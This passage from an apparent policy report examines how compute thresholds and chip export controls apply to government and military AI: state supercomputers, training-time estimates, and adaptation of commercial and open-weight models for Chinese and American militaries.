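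Unlike the older controls, the rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the operator of a foreign data centre needs a licence if it starts to provide restricted access. Operators that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence, and sellers must ask who the data centre's customers are. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also required when someone else trains a model on the chips and supplies it to a restricted customer.

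It is less clear how the rule treats a foreign army that rents compute directly. National Law Review and Morrison Foerster describe the restricted customers as companies, which would exclude an army unless it rented through a state-owned firm. Jones Day uses the wider word "entities". Older controls on military end users may cover some direct rentals. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could clarify this in a later version.

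The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, apparently because it thought it lacked those powers. BIS now says its 2023 rule prohibited the practice all along, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If a court prefers the agency's earlier view, foreign state programmes could again rent chips they are not allowed to buy.

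Licences can also undo much of what the restrictions achieve. After H200 sales to China became possible in December 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that 150,000 of these were for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That is 200 times the number of H100s at which remote access requires a licence. If the chips were all H200s, which have about the same peak speed as H100s, and Tencent linked them together, the cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 22 days.

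None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China, though it can reverse that decision. Members of both parties want to write firmer limits into the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. It would not affect the Pentagon's own purchases.

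The table compares whom each of these rules binds.

| Rule | Person bound | Federal agency | Contractor | Foreign military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Companies training large models; any "entity" with a large cluster | Probably not; a separate memorandum covered military AI | Yes | Only indirectly, through planned reports by US cloud providers on foreign customers |
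| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No developer; taking part is voluntary | Must run the scheme and improve its cyber defence, but need not submit its own models | Only if it volunteers | No |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies, without legal force | No | Only if it signed | No |
| State frontier laws, such as SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on those with large revenues | No, unless Congress consents | Yes, but SB 53 yields to conflicting terms in a federal contract | No practical reach |
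| Chip export controls | Exporters and, for remote access, foreign data centres | Not at home; an exception covers official use abroad | Only when it exports chips or serves restricted customers | Yes in restricted countries, unless BIS grants a licence; close allies are mostly free to buy |

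## State-owned computers and how much training they could do

The exclusions for state developers matter most if governments own computers large enough to train the models that the rules cover. In 2019, governments and universities owned about 60% of the capacity of the world's known AI supercomputers. By 2025, their share had fallen to about 15%, companies owned about 80%, and the rest had mixed ownership, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

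Companies overtook governments because they invested much faster. Between 2019 and early 2025, the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. In March 2025 the largest known public machine was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It had 22% of the performance of the largest known company machine, xAI's Colossus in Memphis.

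The gap has since widened. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large computing sites, estimates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus site, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s. El Capitan has the equivalent of about 44,000, or about 6% as many.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They think coverage is better for governments than for companies, because governments publish more about their projects, so the shift to private ownership may be larger than the figures suggest. That reasoning applies to scientific computers but not to classified ones, which governments have no reason to announce. Ownership figures also understate the computing power a government can use, since public bodies can rent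 time on company machines.

### Machines in service and machines on order

The best public register of large state computers is TOP500, a ranking that computer scientists have published twice a year since 1993. Owners submit results voluntarily. The list ranks machines by speed in 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind that physical simulations need. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which the same chip can often process many times faster, so the ranking is a poor guide to training capacity.

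Five machines on the list are "exascale", meaning they sustain at least 10^18 64-bit operations per second. WTOP's *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026) describes them as the only publicly verified exascale computers, and all five are in public computing centres. The top ten did not change between June and November 2026, and TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new machines on the whole list, the fewest ever. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes the low turnover to new hardware going to AI data centres instead.

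The table includes these five, other notable state machines and the main ones that governments have announced.

| Machine | Operator | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China | About 45,000 Chinese LX2 processors, without AI accelerators | Running; first listed June 2026 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | About 44,500 AMD MI300A | Running; first listed at full scale November 2024 |
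| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | About 38,000 AMD MI250X | Running since 2022 |
| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, US | About 64,000 Intel Max accelerators | Running; exascale since 2024 |
| JUPITER | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany, for a joint European body | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | Running; exascale since November 2025 |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, with UK government funding | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | Running; full service since July 2025 |
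| Asgard | French defence ministry's AI agency | Reportedly about 1,000 Nvidia chips | Opened September 2025; classified |
| Sunway OceanLight | Chinese state computing centre | More than 100,000 Chinese processors | In use since about 2021; few details public |
| Equinox | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Announced October 2025 for delivery in 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell, as first announced | Announced October 2025 |
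| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos National Laboratory, US | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Announced October 2025 |
| AI gigafactories | Public-private consortia in the EU | About 100,000 advanced AI chips each | Planned; the European Commission proposed up to five in 2025 |

Public information is scarcest for China. According to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), the country was known to have several exascale-class computers that it no longer submitted to the list. LineShine, which appeared in June, was an exception, but TOP500 received no other big Chinese system in November. Pilz and colleagues included OceanLight in their data but were unsure whether to count its processors as AI chips.

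China's government publishes a national total. According to an industry ministry official in Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026), the country had 2,592 exaflops of "intelligent computing capacity" at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. (An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second.) Chinese statistics usually count this kind of capacity in 16-bit operations. If this figure does too, it would equal about 2.6 million H100s. The total includes both companies and state centres, so we cannot tell from it how much the army or the security services could use.

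US export controls did not prevent China from building LineShine, which uses a domestic processor. The machine's builder has not disclosed who developed the processor. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026) links the machine's unusual design, which has no accelerator chips, to the US restrictions. The controls may have made the machine worse at AI.

### The Genesis Mission

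The largest state-owned computers planned in the United States belong to the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the programme aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. It connects the computers, data and experimental facilities of the department's 17 national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons.

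In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, and the Department of Energy selected the first 278 projects (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). By November the programme had 297 projects and $2.5 billion in computing and technology from partners (MeriTalk, 2026, *Energy GENESIS*). Microsoft, for instance, offered researchers $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years, so some of the programme's computing takes place on machines that no government owns. Darío Gil, who leads the programme, has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research money to it, Zhang writes.

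Most of the Genesis Mission's work is civilian, but some is military. Its list of national challenges includes designing weapons systems faster, according to Burt. Jamison (2026) reports in *The Genesis Mission* that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, will work on classified AI. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 directs the Secretary of Energy to use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national security. A rule that excluded only military work would be hard to apply to a programme that mixes military and civilian work.

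Solstice is the most important of the new machines for AI training. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes it as the largest AI supercomputer planned for the national laboratories, with 100,000 Blackwell chips. Its smaller companion, Equinox, was due in 2026. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* web page still describes both as in early development.

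It is uncertain how far Solstice will be a state computer. Supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood finds it unclear who is paying for the machine, where it will be located and exactly what research it is for. If Oracle owns the chips and sells most of the computing time to commercial customers, a rule for companies could cover the cluster. If the laboratory owns it, the gaps in the rules for federal agencies apply.

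### From chips to training runs

The cluster formula converts these machines into training runs. El Capitan has 22% of the 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP per second that Pilz and colleagues give for Colossus in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 4.4 × 10^19. This fits a count of 44,500 accelerators at just under 10^15 each. At 35% utilisation, the machine would deliver:

4.4 × 10^19 × 0.35 ≈ 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second

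El Capitan would take 7.5 days to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 75 days to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 53.

Entries in an Epoch AI database imply that each Blackwell chip in Solstice has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. With 100,000 of these chips, Solstice could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the American thresholds, in 66 days.

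| Machine | Assumed peak, 16-bit FLOP per second | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgard, if it has 1,000 H100-class chips | 10^18 | 11 months | 9 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5.4 × 10^18 | 61 days | 20 months |
| JUPITER | 2.4 × 10^19 | 14 days | 138 days |
| Equinox (announced) | 2.5 × 10^19 | 13 days | 132 days |
| El Capitan | 4.4 × 10^19 | 7.5 days | 75 days |
| Solstice (announced) | 2.5 × 10^20 | 1.3 days | 13 days |

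LineShine's training speed is harder to estimate because it has no AI accelerators. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives results for a second benchmark, which is closer to AI work because it mixes high- and low-precision arithmetic. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops, a little above the 15 assumed here, and LineShine reached 7.92. If LineShine could train at that speed, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days. Training would probably take longer, because the benchmark solves a large system of equations, which is a more regular task.

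Speeds in official announcements are often much higher than those in the table. NVIDIA rates Solstice and Equinox together at 2,200 exaflops, or 2 × 10^16 operations per second for each chip, eight times the table's figure. Such speeds are usually for the lowest-precision arithmetic a chip supports, which suits running a finished model better than training one.

The plan for Solstice may also have changed. An Nvidia executive has since said that it will use the newer Vera Rubin chips and reach 5,000 exaflops. TechSpot lists the 8-bit training speed of one version of the Vera Rubin rack as a third of the headline speed. At that ratio, Solstice would have about 1,700 exaflops for training and could complete the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about ten days, if the developers could do all of it in 8-bit arithmetic.

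Several governments already own a computer that could cross the EU threshold within weeks. But El Capitan's 16-bit peak is less than half of the 10^20 operations per second at which Executive Order 14110 required owners to report a cluster. The largest known state machine of the time would therefore have been too small to report, even if the order had clearly covered federal laboratories. Solstice would have been two and a half times the reporting level.

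### What else a frontier model requires

These calculations assume that the owner gives the whole machine to one training run, which state laboratories seldom do. El Capitan is mainly used to check the safety and reliability of American nuclear warheads without test explosions. Capacity Media's *El Capitan topples Frontier as a new exascale supercomputer leads the Top500* reports that the machine also trains AI models, including for classified projects. A 75-day run on the full machine would take a fifth of the year's computing time from the weapons programme and other users. A government could decide that a model was worth this, but the scientists who lost computing time would notice.

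The final training run is also only part of the work. Pilz and colleagues find that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company machines had about ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs, not counting preliminary experiments. Companies can use the spare capacity to test designs, run several projects at once and serve customers. A laboratory that needs its entire computer for one run has no spare capacity to test the design at a realistic scale beforehand.

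Software and networks also make it harder to train AI on state-owned computers. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia chips, but the three American exascale machines use AMD or Intel chips, and LineShine has its own processor and network. Simulation programs often exchange data mainly between neighbouring parts of a simulated object. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to combine their results repeatedly, so a network designed for simulation may leave the chips idle.

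Tests on Frontier suggest that engineers can overcome much of this. In 2023, researchers at Oak Ridge trained models with 22 billion, 175 billion and one trillion parameters at 32% to 38% of the chips' peak speed, close to the 35% assumed here. But these were short runs that did not complete the models' training, and the largest used only 3,072 of Frontier's accelerators, less than a tenth of the machine. Efficiency usually falls as the number of chips grows, and breakdowns become more frequent.

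Public institutions have trained some large models. In 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 of the GH200 chips in Alps, a publicly owned supercomputer. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives an estimated training compute of 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under two-thirds of the EU threshold.

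The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre, instead rented chips from Amazon to train Falcon 180B in 2023. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Both are civilian models that their developers published. They show that a public body can organise a training run of this size, but training them took a small fraction of the compute that the leading companies now have. A classified model could be larger without outsiders knowing.

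To catch up, a government would also have to keep buying new machines. The compute used to train the largest models grew more than fourfold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite, while the computing power of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year. National laboratories typically keep a supercomputer for five years or more, so one that could train a frontier model when new would fall far behind before it was replaced.

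Data and staff are harder to count than chips. Weapons laboratories have experimental results that no company can get, but a general-purpose model also needs trillions of tokens of ordinary text and code. The engineers who know how to manage very large training runs mostly work for AI companies, which pay more than governments. Under NSPM-11, agencies are to use special hiring and pay powers to attract them. Agencies are also normally to start with commercial and open-source models, but may develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

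### Classified computing

A government that wants to use AI on secret data can build its own secure computer, such as El Capitan or Asgard, or rent one from a company with a secure cloud. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, is to receive two machines for national security work, Mission and Vision.

In a classified cloud, a company installs its servers in secure buildings, separates them from the public internet and employs cleared staff to run them. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection to bring AI to its classified networks (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and the more sensitive Level 7. Oracle also has ten cloud regions for the US government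 and its customers, which handle everything from public information to top secret and special access programmes, the most restricted category.

These agreements cover the use of models that companies have already trained, so they reveal little about how much training the Pentagon could do itself. Chips that run a model for soldiers can also train one if a fast enough network connects them. Edwards gives no chip counts for any of the companies, and the size of a secure cloud region is the kind of detail an adversary would want.

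The US government apparently thinks it has too little of this capacity. Section 4(b) of NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), orders a roadmap for giving every military and intelligence agency adequate access to advanced computing. The president's science adviser and budget director must write it with the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA. It should include new high-security AI computing facilities and a range for testing national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

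The deadline was 3 September 2026, 90 days after 5 June. It is not publicly clear whether the officials met it, and the memorandum does not require them to publish the roadmap. If they carry it out, the government will have secure facilities designed for AI, without some of the drawbacks of computers built for simulation. The memorandum does not specify the size of these facilities or call for public reporting on what is trained there.

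### What outsiders can estimate

A large computer is hard to hide completely because it needs electricity and cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) draws on satellite images, permits and company announcements, and sometimes on drone or thermal images. If Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip. Otherwise it estimates the power from visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

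Suppose analysts find an unexplained government building and estimate its power at 30 megawatts, about what El Capitan uses. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the true figure is between 21 and 42 megawatts. Colossus used about 1.5 kilowatts for each of its Hopper-generation chips, and Epoch AI's database implies about 2.4 kilowatts for each Blackwell chip, which is two and a half times as fast as an H100. The building might therefore hold anything from 14,000 H100s at 21 megawatts to 17,500 Blackwell chips at 42 megawatts, equal to about 44,000 H100s.

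Utilisation adds to the uncertainty. In a month, the smaller cluster would perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation, and the larger one would perform about 7 × 10^25 at 60%. The EU threshold lies between these figures, so the analysts could not tell whether one month of training would cross it. They also would not know whether the building was used to train a model at all.

Budgets give an even rougher estimate. The El Capitan project cost $600 million, or about $13,500 per accelerator, while the hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. At those prices, $1 billion in a defence budget might buy anything from 29,000 to 74,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues suggest that public projects often get larger discounts, and estimate that 90% of their cost figures are within a factor of three of the true cost. Procurement notices can reduce the error if they name the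 chip, but a ministry can keep the contract secret or buy through a cloud company.

Estimates are likely to be less accurate for secret sites than for the company sites on which Epoch AI developed its methods. Companies announce their data centres to investors and apply for local permits, while an army may do neither. Epoch AI also focuses on sites that will need roughly 100 megawatts or more when complete, with a lower cut-off outside the United States. A secret American copy of El Capitan would need well under 100 megawatts. For China, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* anonymises the machines and rounds their specifications, so readers cannot use it to identify a particular state computer.

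Sales figures set an upper limit on how many chips governments could own, but they don't show where the chips are. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that its data covered 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation in March 2026, or 26% of the 20.2 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Most of the rest are presumably in smaller commercial data centres. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month, but would account for only 0.5% of the total sold.

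## Adapting existing models for military use with little compute

An army that wants a capable language model rarely has to train one from scratch. It can adapt a model that a company has already trained with 10^25 FLOP or more to military work. The adaptation uses so little extra compute that the thresholds in civilian rules would not apply to it.

### From a general model to a military one

The army first needs a copy of the model. It can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and carry the files into a secure building, and the developer may never find out. It can also ask a company to install a closed model on a secure government cloud. The Pentagon obtained models for its classified networks this way in early 2026. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes the terms. Closed models are often more capable, but the company keeps control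 of the parameters and can negotiate over how the army uses them.

Engineers may then fine-tune the model. They give it thousands of military questions with good answers, measure how far its answers differ from these, and adjust the parameters to reduce the difference. The model learns abbreviations, report formats and the kind of answer an analyst expects.

Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts that change, such as the position of a ship, because engineers would have to retrain it after every update. Instead, they connect the model to databases. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant documents, checks that the user has clearance to read them, and adds them to the model's input. With further connections, the model can run code, query a map or send instructions to other software. None of this involves training, so it doesn't add to the training compute.

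Before deployment, testers try the model on tasks with known answers, and security officials approve it for a particular network. At the Pentagon, this might be a classified network at Impact Level 6 or 7, or a Level 5 network for sensitive but unclassified data.

### Five hours on 64 chips

Suppose an army fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on one billion tokens of military text, roughly the length of 7,500 books. The formula for training compute gives:

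6 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 1/24,000 of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, 64 H100s would finish the job in a little over five hours. Sixty-four chips are also far too few for the new US rule on rented compute to apply, though older controls on military end users might.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below that level. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it instead uses a fixed threshold of one third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk, or one third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

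Fine-tuning all the parameters of Apertus, the Swiss model of the same size, would pass the one-third mark only after five trillion tokens, 5,000 times as many as in the example.

| Amount of training | FLOP | Time on 64 H100s at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | 5 hours |
| One third of 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 17 days |
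| One third of the training compute for Apertus | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3 years |
| One third of 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.7 years |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 14 years |

The one-third rule matters mainly for contractors, since an army that only uses its model internally does not place it on the market. A contractor that fine-tunes Llama and sells the result to a European army would almost never become a model provider under the guidelines. If it did, it would only have to document its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice could take a stricter view.

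There is a practical case for such a lenient rule. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Most are presumably harmless, and a regulator that demanded a filing for each would have little time for the models that matter. But regulators cannot use a FLOP count to tell a customer service chatbot from a targeting assistant if both were built from the same downloaded model.

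### Chinese military use of open-weight models

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, the best-known military adaptation. Two of the six researchers worked at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online. If the records averaged 1,000 tokens and the researchers went through them once, training took about 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than an hour on eight H100s.

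The evidence that ChatBIT works well is thin. The researchers compared it with Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned version of Llama. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A model can do well on these measures and still get an important fact wrong.

Tom's Hardware claimed in the headline of *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open source Llama model* that ChatBIT had around 90% of the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Zhang and colleagues' abstract makes no comparison with GPT-4. The figure may come from the developers of Vicuna, who had claimed that their own model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

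Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what they could achieve, according to the Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Meta had an interest in playing the project down, but her point about the amount of data is sound. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the researchers hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning and command decisions. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. ChatBIT is good evidence that military researchers can adapt an American model without permission, but it does little to show that they gained much by doing so.

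By 2025 the Chinese army's interest had moved to Chinese models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of military procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Private firms won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to a company whose computers mainly use Huawei chips, so the army can run at least some of these tools without American hardware.

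McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one unit's August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A third asked for a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack".

Procurement notices record what units want to buy, and McFaul and Bresnick caution that they do not support comprehensive claims about what the army has adopted. According to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), two committees of the US House of Representatives traced the army's interest in commercial models back to October 2024, when a notice asked for models from the company Zhipu on a military office network, where staff could adapt them. The committees did not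 identify a live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek.

Chinese military researchers also use closed American models, which they cannot download, for distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found the practice widespread among military institutions, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. Researchers in an army intelligence and cyber unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely within military networks.

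The Ukrainian outlet Головне в Україні reports in *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ* that researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video and navigate after losing its radio link. The article also cites experts who say that a distilled model can copy particular abilities of a larger model but not its general intelligence.

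### American models on government networks

The largest American example is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for commercial AI models that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform is approved for Impact Level 5 and is available to more than 3 million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors, over 1.3 million of whom had used it within five months (The Straits Times, 2026, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*).

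The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs". The main features it lists are chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI also offers these features to civilian customers, and they need no new training. It is unclear how much, if at all, OpenAI changed the model's parameters.

Accounts of GenAI.mil's usefulness conflict. The Pentagon claims that the platform has cut many tasks "from months to days", according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). But one official who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that work that took four hours on government systems could be done at home in 20 minutes. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents (programs in which a model carries out several steps by itself),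 connect other software or use the model within an email inbox.

Both accounts are anecdotal. In July the Pentagon was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents, so access may vary between users. But the official complained about missing connections and tools, which better training would not supply.

The Pentagon has shown that it can easily replace the AI models on its classified networks. After a contract dispute, it removed Anthropic's models from the Maven Smart System and replaced them within months. Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge, said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified systems had switched models by September 2026. He also said that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, though he had reason to present the change as a success. Maven's databases and interface can stay in place when the model changes, so the Pentagon can use each new generation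 of commercial models without training any of them.

The Pentagon is also turning to open-weight models, which its engineers can inspect and modify without asking the developer. It has signed agreements for classified networks with Nvidia, for its open Nemotron models, and with the start-up Reflection AI, which had not yet released a model when it signed in May 2026, TechSpot reported. Michael has called such models a priority as an "American alternative" to China's. No results from either agreement have been published, so the benefit remains unproven.

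Militaries can work with the companies that make closed models to refine them for military use. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents about Pentagon contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets and briefings on military operations to support "iterative refinement" of their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. One disputed document also contained a request that OpenAI provide "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon told Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, that this phrase was not in the final contract.

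Under such an arrangement, a company can use military tests to improve the general model it sells to everyone. The civilian rules still apply to the training run, but the regulator would have no obvious way to tell which improvements the Pentagon had requested.

### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks could already read secret documents to answer questions, but they were not trained on them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, each company would train a copy of its model in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. Officials wanted a trial with unclassified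 material, such as commercial satellite images, before using any classified data.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that a model trained on classified data might give more accurate answers about situations that resemble past events the public never heard about. But surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the model, a risk that beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes from the original report. Unlike a search program, which can withhold a document from a user without clearance, a model that has learned the document's contents cannot reliably withhold them. Officials would probably have to classify the whole model as highly as the most secret material used to train it.

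The public does not know whether this training has begun. The contracts that The Intercept obtained were expanded over time to include new deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions, so the contracts don't show whether it has. In July 2026, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about contractual limits on the use of these models, so Congress may not know much more than the public.

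Compute thresholds would be unlikely to reveal the training. Even training a 70-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens of classified text, ten times the amount in the earlier example, would take only 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

### How good the adapted models are

Adapted models are probably useful for translating, summarising, searching and drafting, because the general models they are built on already do these things well. There is much less evidence that they can plan operations or choose targets reliably. Xi'an Technological University claimed that its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. IBTimes UK notes that Reuters could not confirm the claim. The comparison is also odd because it gives the humans only about 17 seconds for each situation, and speed is not evidence that the assessments were right.

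Cheung and Lau collect doubts that Chinese military researchers themselves have raised. Some found that a DeepSeek model occasionally produced unstable or risky advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others reported varying delays, results they could not reproduce when the network was under stress, and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

Model size is a further problem. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. That is more than the combined memory of eight H100s, so R1 cannot run on a small drone. A smaller model fits but usually reasons less well.

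Fine-tuning also has limits. One billion tokens is less than 0.01% of the text used to train Apertus. That is enough to adapt a model's existing abilities to military tasks, but it is unlikely to make a mediocre model capable of finding unknown software flaws or carrying out a long project unaided. Developers usually produce such abilities through better general training, including large amounts of practice on difficult problems, and this training uses most of the compute.

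Some weapons do not need those abilities. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such a model can be small and cheap, and it would be dangerous even if it could not generate text.

### Where chips still matter

McFaul and Bresnick argue that chip controls still affect the Chinese army. To their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. Many of the models the army has requested, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. If controls slow these laboratories down, the army will have weaker models to adapt.

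Running a model for many people also takes far more compute than fine-tuning it. Suppose 1.3 million people, the number who had used GenAI.mil by May 2026, each had a 70-billion-parameter model process 100,000 tokens a day, mostly from documents they gave it to read. At two operations per parameter per token, this would take 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP a day, more than 40 times the compute of the fine-tuning run. That would require about 600 H100s running continuously at 35% utilisation. A real service would need more, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models and most staff work at the same hours.

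The Chinese army still seems to value American chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of notices from between 2023 and 2026 in which it sought American-designed AI hardware. In one, a research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to work with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller Qwen model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the army "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons, but his company profits from selling them to China. TechCentral reports that Reuters could not establish whether chips the army already uses left the United States before the restrictions began.

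Controls are less likely to limit the adaptation of existing models, as in the laboratory's request, than the training or large-scale use of new general models. Sixteen H100s could complete the one-billion-token fine-tuning run in about 21 hours, and smugglers can move sixteen chips much more easily than sixteen thousand. The same sixteen chips would need 57 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

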